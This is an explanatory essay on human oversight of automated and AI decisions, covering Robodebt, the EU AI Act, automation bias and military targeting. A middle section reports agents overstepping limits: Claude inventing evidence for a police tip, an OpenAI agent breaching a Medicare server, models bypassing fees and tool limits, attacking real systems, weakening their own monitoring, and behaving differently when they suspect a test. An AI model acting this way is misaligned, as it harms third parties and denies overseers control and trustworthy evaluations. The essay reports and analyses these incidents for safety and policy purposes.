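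In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law, but officials had given him a false account of how the scheme had developed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading another department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The investigators cleared four other people. They did not refer anyone for prosecution because they lacked enough admissible evidence.

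But automation contributed to the harm. An official who opened the student's file might have noticed that her job had ended in December. The scheme saved money by removing review by officials, so nobody could notice the same mistake in thousands of files.

An AI agent told to average income and demand repayment would have raised the same unlawful debts, and its letters would probably have been more persuasive. But an agent could also have done the work that officials used to do, writing to each employer and comparing payslips with the benefit record fortnight by fortnight. Officials would have needed a great many more staff to do that for the 866,857 possible overpayments in the original plan.

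The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that departments explain in plain language how their systems work. It also recommended publishing the underlying rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. Publication would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's averaging rule, which anyone who has had an irregular job could see. It would reveal less about a language model, because an expert could read all the model's instructions and still not know how it would treat a particular claim.

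### What does the AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, these include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The same website's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) also lists AI used in law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A fixed formula like Robodebt's would probably not count as AI under the Act, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still cover it.

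A system can be high-risk even if it only advises. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples for public benefits:

| High-risk | Outside the category or exempt |
|---|---|
| Recommending whether to grant unemployment benefit | Choosing which official should assess the application |
| Flagging a sickness-benefit claim for a fraud check | Translating the application |
| Answering an official's legal questions about an applicant's case | Looking up a fact, such as the applicant's age |

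Software that summarises medical reports is also exempt, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This review uses some of the time the summary was meant to save, so busy officials will be tempted to skip it.

People applying for licences get less protection. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, warns that scoring tools for permits and licences can shut some groups out of public services, but it lists these tools as an example of systems outside the high-risk category. A driver refused a licence by software alone would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

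The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the AI Act, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state, using a "stop" button or similar procedure. For a benefits system, a safe state would presumably keep existing payments going while halting new refusals and debts.

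The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it allows a human on the loop. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this check if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, whose agencies are the most likely to use the technology.

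None of these oversight requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an online statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the amending regulation made the delay law in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

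A system already in use on the starting date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs a system in November 2027 and does not change its design significantly could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

An agent that works through a claim in many small steps may be harder to oversee than a system that gives one recommendation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the usual models of oversight assume clear points at which a person can intervene. Suppose an agent reads a claim, writes to an employer, updates a record and adjusts a payment. An official who reviewed every step would save little time, while one who checked only monthly totals might find a problem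 only after people had missed their rent.

They propose that people set the agent's rules and values beforehand, along with the conditions for handing a case to a person, and then inspect its records and improve the rules. They think this arguably fits Article 14. Robodebt is a warning about relying on people to correct the rules later, because its officials also set a rule in advance but did not change it for years, despite plenty of evidence that it was wrong.

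### Should agents handle public services?

The British government has commissioned pilots of an AI agent to help people through events such as births, bereavements and changes of job, according to the Smith Institute's *Agentic AI*. How much approval such an agent needs depends on what it does. If it tells a widow which offices to contact, it only advises. If it fills in the forms for her to sign and submit, she approves its work by signing. An agent that reported the death and claimed support without asking her would be taking operational actions, and if it misidentified the person who died, it could stop the wrong person's pension.

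An approval step protects people only if they understand what they are approving. People who confirmed their annual earnings under Robodebt approved a figure on a screen without knowing what the software would do with it.

There is a good case for using agents to speed up public services. Someone who has just lost a job may need money before the next rent payment, and a correct decision that arrives two months late won't help them pay it. Consistency is valuable too, because two officials can read the same form differently. The Smith Institute argues that in regulated settings consistency and transparency can matter as much as speed, as long as people remain in control and can override the system.

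Consistency can also concentrate mistakes on one group. Suppose officials wrongly decide 5% of 100,000 claims, with the errors spread evenly, while software wrongly decides 1%. The software makes 1,000 mistakes instead of 5,000. But if all 1,000 fall on the 4,000 claimants with irregular work, that group's error rate rises from 5% to 25%. An agency that looked only at the overall error rate would miss this.

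One compromise is to let software approve clear claims immediately and send every proposed refusal or debt to an official. If an office receives 1,000 claims a week and 800 are clear, officials have 200 left to examine. At half an hour each, that takes 100 hours a week, or about three full-time staff, compared with about fourteen to check every claim. The staff would have time to phone claimants and check details such as when a job ended.

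Automatic approval can also harm claimants, who may end up in debt if the office overpays them. The office could limit the harm by checking a sample of approvals within weeks, before small overpayments add up over several years and claimants have spent the money.

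## How do AI agents behave when they are given real powers?

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents took unauthorised actions on real websites and servers. In many of them, the agent worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The known harm has been small, but some affected organisations heard nothing for nearly three months.

The companies were testing these agents or using them internally, with an internet connection and nobody approving each step. The agents were not paying invoices or deciding benefit claims. The incidents are therefore an imperfect guide to the agents that customers use, though an agent in a finance office could run into similar obstacles.

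### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model from Anthropic, was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips. The model filled in the form with a false claim that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

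A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip with an invented witness statement, something most people would know not to do without a rule. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but its instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report.

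The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable".

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

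Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and began changing its training. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The Medicare portal

A month before the police tip, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website run by the Australian government. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament.

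The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

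Nobody had given the agent authority over the portal. A flaw in the Medicare server let it in without any credential, so a read-only credential, which can restrain the invoice agent, would not have helped.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs | 54 |
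| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, then waited at least another 29 before emailing the agency. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff took four more days to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach about four days after that.

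Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. At the time, the government thought the agent might have compromised three other systems. It set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The incident also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

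By 16 September, OpenAI had introduced a new process for staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It also began publishing incident reports. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical", though it had taken months to discover or disclose them.

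### Do agents work around restrictions?

Anthropic calls the common behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The Medicare breach fits this description well, since the agent failed to get data from one agency and then broke into another's server. So do the cases where Claude got round a fee or a limit in its web-reading tool.

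The police tip is a poor example of a model working around a restriction, because the form was open to anyone and the instructions did not forbid using it. The model made up evidence to complete a pointless task. A clearer instruction might have prevented that, but it might have done little to prevent the Medicare breach, where the agent had already failed to get non-public data by one route.

Four earlier incidents involved a different mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models were doing the task they had been given, but on real targets instead of simulated ones.

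That explanation is only partly reassuring. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. However, the models in these incidents kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop and never hid what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

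In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

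All of these cases can be explained without a hidden motive. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. The Medicare agent seems instead to have pursued its assigned task by means nobody had allowed.

Persistence is also hard to separate from what makes an agent useful. Suppose a company tells its invoice agent to pay every supplier by Friday, but one supplier is missing from the list of approved accounts. A cautious agent would stop and report the problem, while a persistent one with permission to edit supplier records might add the account itself. The supplier would usually be genuine, and nobody would object.

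### How common is it?

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found nothing else as serious as the four incidents. That is a rate of about one in 120 million, but most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for a breach. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and even in those the model may have had nothing to break into. The search also looked only for serious breaches, so it would not have counted a model that dodged a small fee.

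A more useful figure would be how often agents bypass a restriction when they are able to. Incident reports cannot provide it because an agent that stops when it should causes no incident to report.

The reports also depend on what companies find and choose to publish. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know until a week later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June.

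In another incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff.

There is good evidence that agents at two companies sometimes work around restrictions in several kinds of task, but much less evidence about how often they do it.

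### Simulated nuclear crises

No government is known to have given a language model control of nuclear weapons, so researchers study that possibility with text-based games. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behaviour depended strongly on how the researchers framed the scenario.

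Kenneth Payne of King's College London thought earlier experiments were too short to show how reputation and learning affect a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

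In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

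The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. The paper's 95% figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, not the share in which both used nuclear weapons.

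Even so, the models used tactical nuclear weapons far more readily than any real government has since 1945. Threats rarely worked, and opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but never chose any.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one, while its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it unusually restrained.

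### From a text game to a command centre

A game like this is good for comparing models under the same conditions and finding out what changes their behaviour. It also provides evidence that training models to be helpful and harmless is not enough to ensure they avoid escalation.

We cannot infer from these games how often a deployed military system would recommend a nuclear strike. The prompts described one leader as risk-tolerant and unpredictable, and some described a rising power whose opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner, and a model that conceded territory could lose. A model may have been playing an aggressive leader convincingly, in a contest where nobody could die. No people played the same games, so it is unclear how much calmer they would have been.

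Language models also have a different role in Maven, where they analyse intelligence and perhaps rank targets, and an officer gives the order. The most important result for Maven may be that the models in the study left the concessions unused. If an officer asked such a model for five ways to respond to an attack, all five might involve force, and the officer would have to think of any other option without help.

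Developers have since released stronger models than the three in Payne's study, and these may play quite differently.

### Are newer models better behaved?

On some tests, certain models stay within their limits much more often than others. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a walled-off computer environment, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

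That is a large improvement, though 3.1% would still be too high for many jobs. An agent that met 1,000 such openings in a year would use about 31 of them, compared with 390 for Mythos 5. A real office should have fewer openings than a deliberately weakened sandbox, so the number used there could be much lower.

Companies have also added safeguards around the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

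A model that does well on a safety test can still misbehave in ways the test doesn't cover. Models from the Claude 4 family had sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on Anthropic's test for this kind of behaviour. But Haiku 4.5 later sent a false murder tip to the police, which the blackmail test was not designed to catch.

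The *System Card* (2025) that Anthropic published with Haiku 4.5 left out the full results for three extreme scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, the company wrote that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations.

The problem has grown since then. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a British government test, a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

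Suppose a model leaves its sandbox 39% of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, it will leave the sandbox in only about 1.6% of them, even though its behaviour outside tests has not improved. This worst case combines figures from different tests, and a model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, but a low score alone cannot rule the worst case out.

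A model that suspects it is being tested could also look worse than it is, because it has less reason to hold back if it thinks a war is only a game. The models in Anthropic's hacking incidents had been told that their targets were simulated. But this excuse seems weak for Mythos 5, which kept attacking when testers told it that the target was real.

Records of real work avoid some of these problems because they show what an agent did outside a staged test. They are useful only if they are complete, but OpenAI has reported that some agents weakened their own monitoring. Someone also has to search the records soon enough to act. The Medicare breach was in OpenAI's records for up to 54 days before anyone noticed it.

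## Can a person check decisions made at machine speed?

US forces struck a thousand targets in 24 hours at the start of their war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. One reviewer could not examine each target properly, but a team might. The number of people needed depends on how long each check takes.

| Time per target | Total for 1,000 targets | People reviewing at any moment, round the clock | Eight-hour shifts to fill |
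|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Fewer than 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 | 63 |

Sixty-three reviewers is a large team, but the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 staff. Commanders who wanted every target reviewed for half an hour could probably find enough people.

It is harder to know whether those people would notice a mistake. Suppose 2% of the 1,000 recommendations, or 20, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors lets six through, while one who catches 30% lets 14 through. If both also reject 5% of the 980 sound recommendations, or 49, the better reviewer rejects 63 in total and the worse one 55. A supervisor who looked only at the number of rejections could hardly tell them apart.

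### How many errors do reviewers catch?

In recent experiments with AI agents, reviewers caught far fewer than 70% of the errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one of the largest tests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, which asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one of these commands with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

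The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that software would replace most of these approvals. But its real customers approve 97% of such requests. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that customers approve without reading, though it shows that a careful reviewer would rarely find a reason to refuse.

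People do better with more time, but they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee an agent that wrote short programs. Some programs contained a hidden error that passed the basic automatic tests, and the participants knew the tests were incomplete. They fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five.

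In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did at least one check beyond the required test, but often the wrong one. For example, one program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Skilled programmers fixed more errors than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

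Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

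A real product would probably make fewer mistakes than that, but its users might be no better at catching them. In earlier research, people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If an AI system's error rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, it would almost certainly make fewer mistakes in total, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of them.

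Some approvals depend on what a person wants, so there may be no clear error to find. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying $12 of travel insurance. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. A second group first wrote their own rules, mostly telling the agent to ask them, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions it asked about. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since a traveller may well be glad that an agent rang the airport to confirm a flight. But many people also let the agent read their messages, which few travellers would want.

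### Does it matter what the machine does first?

Automation seems to cause more trouble when it chooses an action than when it only analyses information. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, using the four stages described earlier.

More automation correlated with better performance while the system worked (an average of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1). It also correlated with worse performance when the system failed and people had to take over (−0.34), and with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Maven makes that move when it ranks ways to strike a target, and the invoice agent makes it when it drafts a payment.

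The individual experiments did not all produce the same result, and taking over from a broken machine is a different task from spotting one bad recommendation. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. The overall result is still a reason to be careful about treating a clerk who approves finished payments as equivalent to one who decides what to pay.

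### When does automation bias weaken?

People resist bad advice better when they know the work and have a reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no automation bias in four others. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Five of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice on questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

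In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. They abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and the AI led them to correct their own mistake in another 29. Time pressure did not make the switches to a wrong judgment more common, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse.

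A little knowledge of AI may make people trust it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. After advice from an AI, those with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. These figures count switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they don't directly measure misplaced trust.

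Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so cadets followed its wrong answers an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%.

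This result is encouraging for armies, and military training may partly explain it. But the cadets took the test three years after the public did, with no lives at stake and only ten aircraft to classify. A tired officer who has already classified hundreds of targets that day might do much worse.

Procedures can help too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that people rely on AI less blindly if they must decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations also help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but otherwise they can make people trust it more. The drawback of deciding first is that the reviewer has to do the work the AI was supposed to save.

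A better interface may not be enough to make human checks reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed an agent's assumptions and task requirements. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Can people be too suspicious?

Reviewers also reject or ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors diagnose written cases, one group with the help of a language model and the other with their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model evidently left much of its ability unused,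 either because they distrusted it or because they did not know how to use it well.

The cadets and the public reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure is hard to interpret. The AI gave correct advice in only about half the rounds, so 45% would mean that people rejected nearly all of it. The figure also seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch, so it probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI.

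Reviewers can cause deaths by distrusting a correct system as well as by trusting a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed everyone aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training reviewers only to be more sceptical would not have prevented that mistake.

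### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly from enemy aircraft. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

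The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry published in 2004 found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the aircraft's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

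A person was therefore in the loop and had a minute, three times as long as the shortest check in the table above. But the crew had little independent information to check against. If the radar display shows a Tornado as a missile and the identification system does not identify it as friendly, studying the same display for longer is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

### Twenty seconds for a name

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that officers approved its recommendations after reviewing them for about 20 seconds each. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. He also reported that the system had listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, with an error rate of about 10%.

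The Israeli military disputes this account. It described Lavender as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", according to The Cove, and said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It called the published figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the military's use of Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

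If the original figures were right, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. In the twenty seconds spent on each name, the officer might have noticed a missing record but could hardly have tested the intelligence behind the listing.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commander who set the threshold may still have mattered more than the reviewer. Lowering the required confidence from, say, 90% to 80% could add thousands of names at once. An officer who spent an hour on each name might confirm that it met the threshold without asking whether the threshold was too low.

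### When is waiting more dangerous?

Against some threats, requiring a person to approve each action would do more harm than the machine's mistakes. If a missile will hit a ship in 40 seconds and the crew needs a minute to check the radar track, waiting for the check leaves the ship undefended. Protective relays on a power line also have to act before an engineer could respond.

The same argument can apply to a fraud in progress. Suppose a bank's software flags 100 payments of £5,000 each, of which 20 are fraudulent, and an investigator needs an hour to get to them. If the payments go ahead in the meantime, thieves could take £100,000. If the software holds all 100 for an hour, it delays 80 honest customers. Holding the payments is the better choice unless the average delay costs an honest customer more than £1,250.

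Some evidence also suggests that software can check better than people. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review the commands it let through would have added very little. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

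But the case for not waiting holds only when the harm would arrive before a person could complete a useful check, and when the deadline comes from the threat itself. Many uses of AI do not meet these conditions. An incoming missile leaves a limited time to respond, whereas a commander who wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day has chosen that deadline and could often choose a slower pace at little risk.

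The likely mistakes must also do less harm than the delay. This condition is usually easier to meet when the machine stops an action than when it starts one. A bank can release a payment it wrongly held, but it may never recover one it wrongly sent. An air-defence battery has no similarly cautious option, because both firing and holding fire can kill people. Its owners need to know how often it misidentifies aircraft in the conditions where they will use it, including when many of their own aircraft are in the sky.

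Finally, people need to have narrowed the machine's choices in advance. An air-defence system might fire automatically only at objects above a certain speed, coming from a certain direction, in an area closed to friendly aircraft. Such limits are much harder to set for an AI agent with a broad goal, even when it has to act quickly to stop a theft.

### At what pace does review become a formality?

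The time needed for a real review depends on the job. A clerk can compare two account numbers in ten seconds, while a programmer may need ten minutes to check a short function. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Even so, a manager who expected 12 reviews an hour would allow five minutes for each, which is less than the average even for tasks where participants didn't fix the error.

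A person can check a machine's decision only if there is time to consult something other than the machine's own account. With less time, the reviewer can only judge whether the recommendation looks plausible, and wrong recommendations often do. In a hypothetical scenario from The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike, and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander can decide whether to trust the allied team that spent 16 hours building the case, but has no time to repeat its work.

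Four people working round the clock could spend five minutes on each of the thousand targets. That might allow the kind of internet search and satellite comparison that could have identified the school at Minab. Twenty seconds would not have been enough for that. But even thirty minutes would not reveal that an informant had lied about who was inside a house.

Reviewers will miss some errors however much time they have. A person who examines one case at a time cannot easily notice that the software is making the same mistake in hundreds of others, or that it left a crucial document out of the file. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adds that when agents delegate work to other agents, a failure distorts the commander's view of the situation sooner, which leaves less time to intervene.

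Reviewers may also get worse at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who mainly approve a machine's work gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. For example, a radiologist who has always had the AI's suggestion on the screen may be less able to check its rating against her own than one who has read thousands of mammograms unaided.

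People may be more attentive when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that they read the plans, but it does not show that they catch more errors, since they may reject a plan only because they prefer another.

An organisation can find out how fast its own reviewers can reliably work by planting known errors among the real cases and measuring the share they catch as the pace rises. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors at ten cases an hour but only six at 40 cases an hour, the faster pace has cut the catch rate by more than half. At the 5% catch rate that Anthropic's testers managed after 50 requests, the reviewers would catch one of the 20.

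## What must people keep control of when a machine acts first?

When an agent acts too often for anyone to review each step, people can still set its purpose and limits beforehand. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight in their September 2026 account. It suits jobs in which each mistake is small and correctable, but is poorly suited to missile strikes, where a single mistake can kill everyone in a building.

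### Governing before the agent acts

Their main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But students tend to ask at short notice, so they receive a disproportionate share of the refusals, even though the leader has a duty to supervise them. She would not notice this pattern by checking a single refusal.

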